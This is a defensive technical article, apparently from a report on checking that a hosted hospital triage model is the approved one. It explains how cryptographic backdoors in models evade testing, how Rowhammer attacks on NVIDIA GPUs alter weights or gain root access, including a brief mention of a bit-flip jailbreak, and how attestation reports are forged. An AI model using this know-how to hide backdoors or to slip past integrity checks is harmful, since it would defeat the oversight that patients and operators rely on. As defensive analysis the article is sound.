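In this formula, δL is the extra harm the trigger causes in live use, and (1 − ε)^m is the chance that every test question misses it. If they all miss, the safe and unsafe models have behaved identically and the tester can only guess. The factor of 1/4 is cautious, because a tester who has learned nothing and guesses δL/2 is wrong by δL/2 whether the model is safe or unsafe.

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 live request in 10,000 but in only 1 test question in a million. After 100,000 test questions, the chance that the tester has seen nothing wrong is still 90%. If the hospital instead checked 100,000 live answers against its clean copy, the chance of missing the trigger would be about 1 in 22,000.

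An adaptive tester chooses each question in the light of earlier answers. To defeat clever searching, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a random hash function, so that every possible question has the same chance ε of hitting one. The chance that *m* questions hit any trigger is then at most mε, and the worst-case expected error is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With ε at 1 in 10,000, a tester who asks 1,250 questions has at most a 1 in 8 chance of hitting a trigger, however cleverly they choose them. But triggers scattered like this are, on average, as rare in live requests as in tests, so the model can do only a little harm. This equal rarity is why ε has replaced δ in the formula. The bound also gives no reason to think that a clever search would fail against a trigger that follows a pattern, such as a rare drug name.

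Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in live use but still hidden from a clever tester. A trapdoor one-way function *f* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret, the trapdoor. Each input to the model consists of two strings, *x* and π, and the trigger fires when f(π) = x. Somebody with the trapdoor can find the matching π for any *x*, and so can make the trigger fire on every live request. A tester without the trapdoor cannot do this, and a random pair fires the trigger with probability 2^(−n), where *n* is the length of each string in bits. Srivastava concludes that a tester with realistic computing power can do only negligibly better than a coin toss at telling the unsafe model from the safe one.

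This requires that the tester be unable to compute *f*, even forwards. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, compute x = f(π), and send the pair to the model to set off the trigger at once. *f* could plausibly stay hidden inside a closed model that people reach only through an interface, but someone who holds the altered weights might be able to extract it.

The paper also assumes that the safe and unsafe models agree on every untriggered input. This makes detection harder, because a tester learns nothing from a question that misses the trigger. If the backdoor slightly changed ordinary answers, those answers would give the tester some evidence. Another assumption makes detection easier. The two models' answers to a triggered question never overlap, so the tester needs only one such question to tell the models apart.

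δ can be larger than ε only if the tester never sees live requests. This assumption matters most for the hospital, which does see live requests and keeps the answers its patients received. If someone inside the host adds a matching code to live requests, the hospital can still rerun its recorded requests on its clean copy and find different answers. The sampling rule then applies with δ in place of ε, and if every live request triggers the change, the first check finds it.

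Srivastava notes that these results are worst-case and do not show that ordinary training produces such models. The preprint is also rough in places, and its proof of a further result, about inspecting a model's internals, still contains abandoned attempts at a correction. The results above do not depend on that proof.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a tester who has a model's weights may do no better than one who can only ask it questions. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

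A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish models that contain it from honestly trained models. For black-box undetectability, the algorithm can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. For white-box undetectability, it also receives a complete description of the model, including its weights.

The black-box construction works on any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the component gives whatever output the attacker wants. Otherwise, the original model classifies the input. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and modified models differ.

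A simpler version in the paper uses a checksum instead of a signature, and a given input passes it by accident with probability 2^(−n). If *n* is 64, a tester trying 1,000 random inputs a day would need about 50 trillion years on average to trigger the backdoor. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added component, so they say that someone who examines the model itself may be able to detect the backdoor.

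No efficient test can detect the white-box construction, but the proof covers only a few simple kinds of model. The main one uses random Fourier features, a method in which training draws a large set of random weights, leaves them fixed and learns only how to combine their outputs. The attacker follows this procedure on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers. They look like draws from a bell curve but contain a faint pattern along the direction of a secret vector. Adding that vector to an input flips the sign of every feature and therefore the model's decision. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from properly drawn ones would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

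With this backdoor, unlike the signature version, anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can subtract one from the other to obtain the secret, then use it on any input. Whether this backdoor could survive further training is an open question. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the theorem does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in the triage model. The signature version can be made to survive further training, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change it at all.

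The hospital can still use a trusted reference to detect either kind of backdoor when an attacker adds it to an approved model. Undetectability means that an auditor who has only the suspect file cannot tell whether it is one of the vast number of files that honest training, with its random choices, could have produced. The hospital only needs to check whether the served file is the one it approved. Adding a backdoor changes the file, and therefore its hash.

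To find the signature backdoor, though, the hospital has to compare the files or check live answers against the clean copy. It could put a million questions of its own to both the approved model and the served one without finding a difference. Checking live answers works, as quickly as the sampling rule allows, because the attacker has to trigger the backdoor to gain anything from it. Neither comparison helps if the developer planted the backdoor before the hospital approved the model, since the reference copy then contains it too. And if the host computes the hash itself, the hospital still has to trust the host to report it truthfully.

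A recent preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), shows that attackers who can only poison training data are more limited. It considers triggers that an attacker installs purely through the labels on training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

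This result mainly helps a defender who has already collected examples of the trigger, perhaps after an incident. Reconstructing a trigger is a different task from noticing that there is one. The proof also does not cover attackers who manipulate the randomness of training or edit the weights directly, and a host that tampers with a finished model can edit its weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

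A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers, so that a tiny change to the input has little effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

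*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers a method with stronger guarantees under narrower conditions. The paper compares the method to hand-washing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from 1980s work on self-correcting programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 30, and has the program compute 7 + 30, which is 37, and 5 − 30, which is 75 modulo 100. The program then adds 37 and 75, which gives 12. It gets all three steps right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of error falls quickly. The method works even if the program gives a wrong answer to 7 + 5,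 because the user doesn't ask for that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. If the pattern is linear, a customer who wants the answer for one input picks two random points on a straight line through it. He asks the model about both points, uses its answers to calculate the answer for his input, repeats the process with new points and takes the median. Each point on its own looks like any other random input, so a model that is accurate on nearly all inputs will nearly always be accurate on the points he picks. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas the number of examples needed to learn a linear model from scratch does.

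The method magnifies small errors. With *n* input variables, the model's error on ordinary inputs must be 20*n* times smaller than the error the customer can accept in the corrected answer. For 100 variables, that is a factor of 2,000. A refined version reduces this factor, as long as the noise in the true data is not malicious.

Another of their methods produces a whole clean model. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of input variables matter, then estimates the importance of each combination from fresh data. The result is practically the same whichever accurate model the customer starts with, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing a particular one.

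The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the customer can test with a small random sample. The true answers must also follow one of the patterns the method can handle, which the customer generally has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable. If the true answers have no structure, learning the answer to one question gives no information about the others, so cleaning the model takes at least as much work as training a new one.

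A triage model that writes free text fits none of the patterns in the paper. The proofs also assume that the suspect model is a fixed function, but a dishonest host can remember earlier questions, notice that two of them belong together and change its behaviour. So even for simpler models, the method is better suited to a customer who holds the model file than to one who reaches the model through a host.

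### When the alarm is wrong

We have assumed so far that a clean service never sets off an alarm. But most tests that compare answers sometimes raise false alarms, because machines round numbers differently and models pick words partly at random. The false-alarm rate is the chance that a check reports a change when there is none, and its effect depends on how common tampering is.

Suppose 1 in 100 hosted services is altered, and a test detects 95% of altered services. Out of 10,000 services, 100 are altered and the test detects 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on some of the 9,900 clean services.

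| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Chance that a service is altered after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 990 | 9% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% | 1 in 2,000 |

In general, if a fraction *r* of services is altered, *d* is the detection probability and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

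rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

The last column of the table shows that a pass lowers the chance of tampering from 1% to about 0.05% at all three false-alarm rates. But this assumes that the test has a 95% chance of detecting the attacker's change. If he has chosen a kind of change that the test detects only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of tampering only from 1% to 0.95%, even at the lowest false-alarm rate.

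False alarms are a bigger problem when the hospital checks single answers, because in this example altered answers are much rarer than altered services. The hospital's 1,000 daily checks include an altered answer about once every 10 days. If the comparison wrongly flags 1 clean answer in 1,000, it produces about one false alarm a day, so only 1 alarm in 11 is right. Staff have to investigate every alarm, and after a few weeks of mostly false ones they may become less careful.

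The hospital could set a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000, but the check then recognises only half of the altered answers. The hospital now gets one false alarm every 100 days and one correct alarm every 20 days, so 5 alarms in 6 are right. But the average number of altered answers before the first catch doubles to 200.

Repeating a test can help too, if its mistakes are independent. With a 10% false-alarm rate, two independent alarms about the same service are right 48% of the time, compared with 9% for a single alarm. But if the false alarms come from a lasting difference between the host's processors and the hospital's, the second test will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

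These figures also depend on the share of services that attackers have altered, which the hospital can only guess. If that share is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, only 9% of alarms are correct, even for the test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Comparing hashes largely avoids this problem, because a mismatch means that the host's file differs from the approved one. The reason may still be innocent, such as an update that nobody told the hospital about.

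## Experiments on altering a model while it runs

A matching hash shows that a host's weight file was correct at the time of the check. The host then copies the weights from disk into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, and may use that copy for weeks to answer requests. This leaves a gap between check and use. If the server checks the file's signature at 9:00 and an attacker changes the copy in memory at 9:01, the signature is still valid and a fresh hash of the file still matches, but users get answers from a different model.

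The host may not know about the change, because the attacker could be another customer on the same machine or a malicious program inside the serving stack. Since 2025, a group at the University of Toronto has published three attacks on NVIDIA cards in which the attacker starts with only an ordinary program that has no special privileges.

### One bit in one weight

All three attacks use Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips. A chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are packed tightly in rows. When a program reads one row very rapidly, charge can leak from cells in nearby rows until a bit there flips from 0 to 1 or the reverse. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to touch, just by reading its own. To prevent this, modern chips refresh the rows near any row that is accessed unusually often, but attackers have repeatedly found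 ways around this protection.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card. They used an RTX A6000 with error correction switched off. This is a 48 GB workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found eight bits that would flip in the four memory banks they tested. They then ran five well-known image classifiers and arranged for a weight to be stored on one of the vulnerable bits. They made 50 attempts for each combination of model and flip, targeting a different weight each time, and reported the worst damage.

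One of the classifiers, ResNet50, normally classifies about 80% of test images correctly. After a single flip, it classified only 0.08% correctly. The other four models did about as badly, which is roughly the accuracy of guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

The damage depends on which bit flips. These models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent, as in scientific notation. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, so 0.01 becomes about 655, and that one weight dominates the calculations that depend on it. Two of the four flips the team tried hit that bit. The other two hit the fractional part, where they could change a weight by at most 6%, and accuracy barely changed. With 32-bit weights, none of the flips hit the top exponent bit, so the attack did little.

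Hospital staff would quickly notice a triage model that was right one time in a thousand, so the experiment is weak evidence of subtle tampering. But it is strong evidence of the gap, because one wrong bit among hundreds of millions made the model useless, and no check on the weight file could have found that error. Flips can also do more than make a model useless. The team's next paper mentions other work in which Rowhammer on a GPU jailbroke a language model, so that it complied with requests it should refuse.

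Each vulnerable bit on the A6000 flipped in only one direction, so an attacker with no other access would find it hard to restore the original weight. The change would normally stay until the host reloaded the model. A hash of the copy in memory, rather than the file on disk, would detect the change.

### Tampering that leaves the weights intact

The second attack would pass even that check. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program can use. On the same type of card, again with error correction off, an unprivileged program corrupted its own entries in these tables. It could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other programs' data.

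The team used this access to change cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of routines for matrix arithmetic, which the victim's models relied on. They disabled one of the 5,436 branches in the library's code, which are points where a program chooses which instruction to run next. In an earlier trial, 1,000 randomly chosen changes over 24 hours had failed to produce one that damaged all the models. Disabling this branch cut the accuracy of the same five classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Running times changed by less than 7%, and four of the five models ran slightly faster.

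The attack changed only the copy of the library in GPU memory, which users normally cannot inspect. The weights and the library's file on disk stayed the same. Lin and colleagues call this stealthy, and the cause is indeed hard to detect, but the effect is as obvious as before. An engineer at the host would probably hash the weights, find nothing wrong and restart the service. That would load a clean copy of the library, removing both the fault and the evidence.

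The access the team gained matters more to the hospital than what the team did with it. A program that can write anywhere in the GPU's memory could set the weights to chosen values, or change a prompt or an answer while it is in that memory. In the experiments on models, the team only destroyed accuracy. But it also copied a language model's weights out of a running server, which shows that it could find them.

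The team then used the GPU to take over the host computer. NVIDIA's driver, the software that the rest of the computer uses to control the GPU, accepted some data from the GPU without checking it. The team exploited this to gain root access (full administrative control). Of the five positions described earlier, the attacker had moved from customer on the same machine to administrator of the host, and could then tamper with any check that runs as ordinary software on that machine. The attack did leave one trace, since the GPU needed a reset afterwards.

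### When memory corrects its own errors

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory seemed to be a simple remedy for both attacks. It stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair small errors. NVIDIA recommended switching it on. In *GPUHammer*, a security notice about the first attack, AMD told owners of its cards with the same type of memory that the hardware would either fix the corruption or report it.

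That holds as long as few bits flip close together. In the textbook version of such a code, any two valid patterns differ in at least four positions, so the hardware can correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three flip, the data may be one bit away from a different valid pattern. In that case, the hardware flips the fourth bit as a correction and produces a valid pattern that is wrong.

The third attack produced such errors. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to disturb the memory much more intensely and tested it on four types of NVIDIA workstation card. With ECC off, they counted between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first attack. NVIDIA does not disclose how its error-correcting code works, but the team inferred that each extra byte protects 16 bytes of data, enough for eight 16-bit weights. They found 387 places where two bits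 had flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three bits had.

Those counts indicate the errors ECC would have had to handle. The team could test ECC directly only on the A6000, because the cloud company that supplied the other three cards did not let customers switch it on. In four banks of the A6000's memory, they recorded 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, and one case in which the card wrongly reported three flipped bits as one corrected error.

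The silent error was enough to obtain root access on the host by the same route as in the second attack. Some of the detected errors were enough too. When the A6000 finds an error that it cannot repair, it stops every program on the card, but only after about 10 milliseconds. Programs can go on using the corrupted data during that time, and the attack needed less than 1 millisecond. This delay is another gap between check and use, inside the defence itself.

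The attack is hard to set up. The team spent about four days finding suitable bits on the card, although the final stage took under two minutes. The version of the attack that uses detected errors also required a particular memory protection on the host to be off. In the experiments with ECC on, the attacking program ran on a machine that no other customer was using. The result is therefore better evidence of a threat from malicious software in the host's own serving stack than from another customer sharing the machine. None of the experiments with ECC on altered a model, though someone with root access could easily do so.

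A less ambitious attacker could crash the card, though the hospital would then know that something was wrong. The A6000 had about one unrepairable error an hour, and each one stopped everything running on it. If recovery takes 18 minutes, the average that Lin and colleagues take from earlier work on cloud machines, the card is out of action for about five and a half hours a day.

### Which cards are affected

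NVIDIA responded with Security Notice 5873, which The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) dates to 21 August. OSG (2026), whose members pool computers for research, passed the guidance on to its administrators. It names four cards on which the researchers demonstrated bit flips: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. All are Ampere-generation cards with GDDR6 memory.

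Some press coverage has conflated the findings. The Next Web reports root access with ECC enabled on all four cards, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), from The Hacker News, names only that card.

| Card | Flips with ECC off | Result with ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | About 114,000 per GB | 94 unrepairable errors, one silent error, root access |
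| RTX A5000 | About 378,000 per GB | Not tested |
| RTX A4500 | About 75,000 per GB | Not tested |
| RTX A4000 | About 73,000 per GB | Not tested |
| A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090, laptop RTX 3080, Ada-generation workstation cards | None in the 1 GB tested on each | Not tested |

Lin and colleagues say the cards in the last row may resist Rowhammer or may need a different pattern of reads. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA's notice states that the same patterns caused no flips on the tested devices with GDDR6X or HBM2e memory. Many data-centre cards, including the A100, use HBM (high-bandwidth memory). The Toronto team had also failed to flip bits on an A100 in 2025. Nobody in these experiments flipped three bits together, but the team argues that doing so could still lead to root access on such cards, because they rely on error correction of the same strength.

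A hospital can ask its host which cards serve the triage model and whether ECC is on. It should not assume ECC is on, because Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. One reason to leave it off is that ECC slows machine-learning programs, by 3% to 10% in the team's 2025 tests on an A6000, and takes up about 6% of the memory.

According to OSG, updating the driver does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware. The researchers plan to release their attack code on 15 November 2026. More people will then be able to test other cards and attack the vulnerable ones.

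### What a hash of the weights does not cover

The altered library shows that a model can misbehave even when none of its weights have been changed. Several other things that affect a model's answers are also outside the weight file.

While a language model handles a conversation, it stores intermediate results in a temporary memory, the key-value (KV) cache, so that it need not process the whole text again for each new token. Changing numbers in this cache can change how the model treats the nurse's message, even though the message and the weights stay the same. An attack called CacheTrap targets this memory. The hospital cannot keep a reference hash for the cache, because its contents differ in every conversation and the server discards them when the conversation ends. If the hospital saved the request, it can still run the request again on its own copy of the model, which builds a new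 cache.

The server could also store a checksum with each cache entry and verify it whenever the model reads that entry. This would expose most random bit flips, but not changes made by an attacker who controls the serving software, since that software would calculate a correct checksum for the altered entry.

An attacker can also tamper with the software that prepares the model's input. Suppose the hospital offers a phone app in which a small model judges photographs of skin rashes. The app first shrinks each photograph and converts its colours into numbers. If somebody alters that code to swap red and blue, the model will assess a rash of the wrong colour, and its weight file will still pass every check. Signing the whole app instead of only the weight file would cover this step, at least until the app runs on a phone that the attacker controls.

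Even with the right weights, software and input, the answer depends on the chip doing the arithmetic correctly. HAMLOCK, another attack, splits a backdoor between the model and the chip, so an auditor who receives only the model can find only part of it. If that part was already in the weights when the hospital approved them, their hash will still match. The hospital may do better to compare answers than files, provided that its own chip is of a different make, because the same request could then produce a wrong answer on the host's machine and a right one on the hospital's.

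Hashing the weights in memory may also fail to reveal tampering if an attacker controls the page tables. Each program reaches memory through its own tables, so an attacker who can edit them could, in principle, direct the hashing program to an approved copy of the weights and the model to an altered one. A dishonest host can do the same with two disks.

### What each defence can do

| Defence | What it does | How long a change in GPU memory can go unnoticed | Who could disable or get round it |
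|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check when the server loads the file | Prevents the use of an altered file | Until something else reveals it | The administrator; anyone who changes memory after loading |
| Signature check on the GPU | Prevents the use of a file altered on disk or on its way to the GPU | Until something else reveals it | Anyone who can alter the checking code or change memory afterwards |
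| ECC memory | Corrects one flip; detects two; may miss three | No time for one flip once the data is read; about 10 milliseconds after detection for two; indefinitely for three | The administrator; anyone who can write to memory normally |
| Repeated hash of the weights in memory | Detects | Up to the time between hashes, or indefinitely if the attacker restores the weights before each one | Anyone with root access |
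| Control over which host memory a device can reach | Prevents some takeovers of the host | Does not examine GPU memory | The administrator; an attacker who exploits the GPU's driver |

ECC detects bit flips, whether accidental or deliberately induced by an attack such as Rowhammer, but it cannot detect tampering done through normal writes. When a program writes a new value to memory in the normal way, the hardware calculates new check bits to match. An administrator who replaces all the weights of the triage model will therefore cause no ECC errors. Neither will an attacker who has already used Rowhammer to gain write access and now changes the weights through normal writes.

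The card's error counts can still give a warning. NVIDIA advises administrators to watch for corrected errors, uncorrected errors and unexpected resets. A sudden rise in corrected errors may mean that someone is searching for vulnerable bits. However, in the GPUThor experiments the corrected-error counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stopped rising. The card also takes damaged rows out of use, which is another sign, but silent errors do not trigger this. An attacker who already has root access could presumably falsify the counts.

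Repeated hashing is more useful when the attacker cannot undo the change. Suppose the host hashes the weights in memory every hour. The hospital sends about 4,200 requests an hour, so a lasting change can affect up to that many answers before the next hash reveals it. Hourly hashing is a reasonable defence against the first attack, whose flips stay in place.

An attacker with full write access can do better by altering the weights for, say, 5 seconds while the model answers one patient and then restoring them. If the hashes come at fixed times, he can avoid them. If each comes at a random moment within the hour, it has a 1 in 720 chance of falling within those 5 seconds, so he will alter 720 answers on average before a hash detects the change. Rerunning answers finds such brief changes sooner than hashing the weights does. The hospital reruns 1 answer in 100, so it will catch him after 100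 altered answers on average, as long as it recognises every wrong answer it checks.

Checking more often helps, but checking at the moment of use is better. *RADAR*, the checksum scheme described earlier, does this for weights and leaves almost no gap between check and use, though an administrator can bypass it. For page tables, Lin and colleagues recommend a stronger version of this method, in which the hardware stores a code that nobody can forge without a secret key. They expect it to stop their attack entirely, because the GPU would reject a corrupted entry before using it.

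Sentry moves authentication onto the GPU. A check there can detect changes made to the weights on the way from the disk, which a check on the main processor might miss if it finishes before the transfer. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the check will miss later changes unless the GPU repeats it. The second Toronto attack poses a particular problem for this approach, because an attacker who can rewrite a matrix library in GPU memory may be able to rewrite the authentication code too. Neither change would appear on disk.

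One of the GPUThor routes required a memory protection, the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), to be off. This hardware restricts which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach, so it can stop a corrupted GPU from writing directly over the operating system. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two other attacks, by separate research teams, that gain full control of the host only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default in the machine's start-up settings. Switching it on is therefore worthwhile, although it does not protect weights inside the GPU.

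According to OSG, NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU "can block or substantially limit" the route to root access. The experiments support "substantially limit" more than "block". GPUBreach obtained root access with the IOMMU on, because the GPU is still allowed to write to memory that its driver uses, and the driver used data from that memory without checking it. GPUThor did the same using its silent error. A driver that checked all data from the GPU would close this particular route without new hardware.

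Devices other than GPUs can also access a server's memory. Lin and colleagues cite Thunderclap, an earlier experiment in which a specially built device took over computers even with the IOMMU on. An attacker who controls such a device does not need Rowhammer, and ECC will not report the changes he makes.

The hospital can avoid sharing a GPU with hostile customers by paying for its own. Lin and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, its version of a trusted execution environment, assigns whole GPUs to one customer, so no other customer's data shares their memory banks. That would have blocked the 2025 attack between customers. It does not remove malicious software that arrives with the hospital's own service. The hospital also still has to rely on the hardware's evidence that the mode is on, and attackers have learned to forge that evidence too.

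## Experiments on forging the hardware's own evidence

Attestation protects the hospital only if the host cannot forge the chip's signed report. In autumn 2025, academic researchers announced three attacks that let someone with physical access to a server steal the signing key or bypass attestation in other ways. The equipment cost $1,000 or less. In May 2026, two researchers in China published a way to extract an even more valuable secret from an older AMD processor using software alone.

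### From challenge to decision

The details of attestation differ between manufacturers. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. Going by *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) and *SoK* (2025), the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The hospital's verifier sends a fresh nonce, which the report must contain.
2. The processor measures the software, which means that it computes hashes of what it loads into the protected virtual machine and keeps them in special registers.
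3. The processor puts these measurements and the nonce into a report. A small Intel program called the quoting enclave checks that the report came from this machine and signs it with an attestation key.
4. The machine generated that attestation key itself, so the hospital has no reason to recognise it. A second Intel program therefore signs it with the chip's provisioning certification key (PCK), and a certificate from Intel vouches for the PCK. The hospital needs to know only Intel's own public key in advance.
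5. The verifier checks every signature in the chain, then compares the nonce with the one it sent and the measurements with its trusted reference. It should also reject out-of-date firmware and any key that Intel has revoked. If everything matches, the hospital can open an encrypted channel to the virtual machine and send it patients' symptoms.

AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, has a shorter chain. A separate security processor on the chip signs the report with a key it derives from a secret built into the chip.

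The hospital also needs evidence about the GPU that runs the triage model. An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode signs its own report with its own key. Typically, software inside the protected virtual machine requests this report, checks it and sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU before sending any weights or prompts. The processor's report covers that software, so if the processor's report is genuine, the hospital can infer that approved software checked the GPU. If it is forged, the hospital does not know which GPU is running the model or whether that GPU is in confidential mode.

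### What a valid report leaves open

A valid result proves that someone with a recognised key signed these measurements together with this nonce. To conclude that the approved triage model is answering its requests, the hospital must also assume that only the chip can use the key, that the measurements cover everything that affects the answers, that nobody has changed the software since the processor measured it, and that the hospital's connection leads to the machine that produced the report.

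The measurements can have gaps even when the key is safe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes earlier work by Takekoshi and colleagues on the hardware description tables that a host passes to a virtual machine at startup. The startup measurement doesn't cover these tables, and a malicious host can use them to insert code into the core of the protected system. The hospital would then receive a genuine report about a machine that is running the host's code. Weights are another likely gap, because a service usually loads them after startup. The report covers them only if the measured software checks their hash before using them.

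### Three attacks through the memory slots

All three attacks of autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but on current servers the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. They can then work out a key if the program using it reads different stored values depending on the key's bits.

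WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue, used this weakness against Intel servers with DDR4 memory. The interposer recorded traffic without changing it. According to SecurityWeek, the team extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. It then forged reports for two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret, and obtained the keys that protected their contracts, which let it decrypt contract data across each network.

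Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampers with the memory traffic as well. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor does not guard. The same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, did something similar, and Intel and AMD then added a check for duplicate addresses at startup. The new interposer behaves normally during startup and creates the duplicates later. KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros and the attack requires "limited physical access to a server's motherboard".

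Both attacks worked only on the older DDR4 memory, but in late October 2025 TEE.fail showed that DDR5 memory can be attacked too. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in a conference poster about the attack, describe building a DDR5 interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The researchers also had to modify the server's operating system to route the data they wanted through the one memory channel they could monitor. This isn't much of an obstacle for a host, which controls the operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

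| Attack | Access | Equipment | Memory | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access and control of the protected program's timing | Up to $1,000 | DDR4 | An Intel attestation key, then forged reports |
| Battering RAM | Brief physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | DDR4 | Secrets from protected memory, and a way round attestation |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and a modified operating system | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | An Intel PCK, then forged reports; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

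TEE.fail is the most worrying of the three for the hospital because it extracted the PCK, the key that certifies attestation keys. With it, Chuang and colleagues could create their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked, on any computer. The machine they took the PCK from had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a machine with all current fixes, so a stricter policy on firmware versions would not have excluded that machine.

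The attack also bypassed NVIDIA's confidential computing, although Chuang and colleagues do not report stealing a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. The nonce did not prevent this, because a genuine GPU will sign any nonce it receives. Only the processor's report tied the GPU's report to the rest of the machine, and they could forge the processor's report. They demonstrated the attack on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX. Both applications, one of which was a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any hardware protection.

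The poster does not describe altering a model's answers, but nothing in the setup would have prevented it. A host in the same position could run an altered triage model on an ordinary GPU while the hospital's verifier received a flawless report for the approved one. Encrypting the requests so that only an attested machine can read them would not prevent this, because the forger chooses which encryption key appears in the report.

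### Why a stolen key looks genuine

A verifier checks a signature by computing

Verify(public key, report, signature)

which returns either "valid" or "invalid". None of the three inputs depends on where the signer's computation took place. If a thief signs a report with the chip's private key, the result has the same mathematical properties as one from the chip itself. Fresh nonces do not help, since the thief can sign those too, and a more careful verifier would repeat the same calculation and get the same answer.

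Someone who steals the key from one server can forge reports for many machines, because the only thing in a forged report that has to be true is the identity of the chip the key came from. The reports could describe 500 machines that do not exist, or that exist but have no protection, and the compromised server does not need to stay switched on.

The chip's identity can still help reveal forged reports. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to a chip ID, a unique number for the processor, and a thief who forges reports cannot change that link. All 500 imaginary machines would therefore share one chip ID. If each belongs to a different customer, each customer sees that ID once and has no reason for suspicion, but a public log of chip IDs would show the same ID for all 500 machines. Some repetition would have to be allowed, because one real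 server can run many virtual machines. The log also would not reveal a host that used the stolen key only for the hospital.

### Stealing the secret without touching the machine

Unlike the other three attacks, Shen and Qin's does not need someone in the server room. They assumed an attacker who has full administrative control of the host and can replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, which administrators can do remotely. They targeted AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP.

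AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a break-in to old firmware would not compromise newer versions. The chip starts from a root secret and hashes it repeatedly:

s₂₅₅ = root secret, sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware with security version *v* receives a key derived from s_v. Someone who breaks into version 5 can hash s_5 repeatedly to get the keys for versions 4, 3 and so on. To get the key for version 6, they would have to reverse the hash function, which is infeasible. So if the hospital accepts only reports from version 6 or later, keys stolen from version 5 should do no harm.

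This protection fails if an attacker gets the root secret, because he can use it to compute the key for every version. Shen and Qin loaded old, vulnerable firmware and ran their own code on the security processor. They found that the chip blocked software from reading the fuses that store the root secret but not from writing to them, and write access was enough to deduce the secret. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, including the newest.

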